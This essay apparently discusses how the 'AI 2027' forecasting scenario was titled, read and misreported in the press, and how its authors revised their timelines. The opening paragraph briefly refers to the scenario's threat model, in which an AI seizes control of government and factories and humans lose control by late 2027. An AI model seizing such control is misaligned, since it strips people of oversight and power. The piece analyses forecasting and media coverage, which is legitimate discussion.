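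Kaveh, the physicist who doubts that AI could carry out a global attack, separates the two claims in his title, *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He then takes *AI 2027* as his authoritative example and calls it "a foundational text in AI existential risk". The scenario is influential, but the general argument for existential risk is decades older. He also concentrates on how the AI kills everyone in 2030 and leaves aside people's loss of control at the end of 2027, which Lifland considers decisive. Even if the killing proved impractical, an AI that had already taken over the government and the factories would still be in charge.

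### How much the title is to blame

Lifland told AXRP that readers focused on the timeline more than the team had expected, partly because of the name *AI 2027*. Some fixated on exactly 2027, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. The scenario drew about as much attention as he had thought possible in the best 10% of cases, so many people saw the title without reading the footnotes.

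He didn't regard all of this as a misunderstanding. Many readers concluded that superhuman AI could arrive quickly, and he said that was roughly what the team had meant to say. Since the team wanted people to think about the date, they can fairly complain about a journalist who wrote that they were certain of it, but have less reason to complain about one who treated it as the main news.

The title can't fully explain the misreadings. Industriemagazin's readers saw the same title and got an accurate account. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten by the co-author who had rewritten the drafts, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so the uncertainty was public from the first day. And El Louadi attributed a deadline to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which has no year in its title or its argument. He may have taken the date from *AI 2027*, in which case a famous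 scenario can lead readers to attribute its date to works that never had one.

More scenarios with other dates might have weakened that effect. The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternatives, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the team's next major work, came out in July 2026 and describes a plan the team recommends. While they were preparing it, Lifland said that AGI in the new scenario would probably arrive around 2030 by default. Readers who take the year in the title as a forecast will wrongly think the team pushed everything back by thirteen years.

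News habits also played a part, because an expert changing his mind about the end of the world makes a better story than a new model with wider error bars. That story needs a single well-known person and a single date, and *AI 2027* provided both. However, the person who changed his mind was only one of several forecasters, and the date wasn't a prediction of when the world would end.

### After the forecast returned to 2027

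In January 2026, the team corrected journalists who had made it sound too sure of one year. Yet on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues gave an update a title that had the same effect, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The title omits their condition that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, and "after all" encourages readers to judge the team by whether 2027 proves correct.

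*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网, was one of the fuller press reports and was better than its headline, which says that a former OpenAI researcher has changed his position. It included the condition about a slowdown, and it warned that METR had only guessed at AI's share of the acceleration and that the public report left out some of the supporting evidence. It also reported that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions. The headline was about a superhuman AI researcher, not the end of humanity. The one error was in the summary, which said the forecast had moved five months earlier. The present speed-up is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, but the forecast itself moved by more than that.

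凤凰网 quotes Kokotajlo as saying that his own reaction was fear, sadness and anger. That reaction is hard to explain if the dates were only meant to get attention.

The forecasting company FutureSearch had already described how the authors drifted towards its more cautious dates during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026. These shifts don't show whether AI will destroy humanity. If a delay of three years showed that it wouldn't, as some people thought, then the return to earlier dates should show that it will, and hardly anyone would accept that.

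In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting to the update by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a serious possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.
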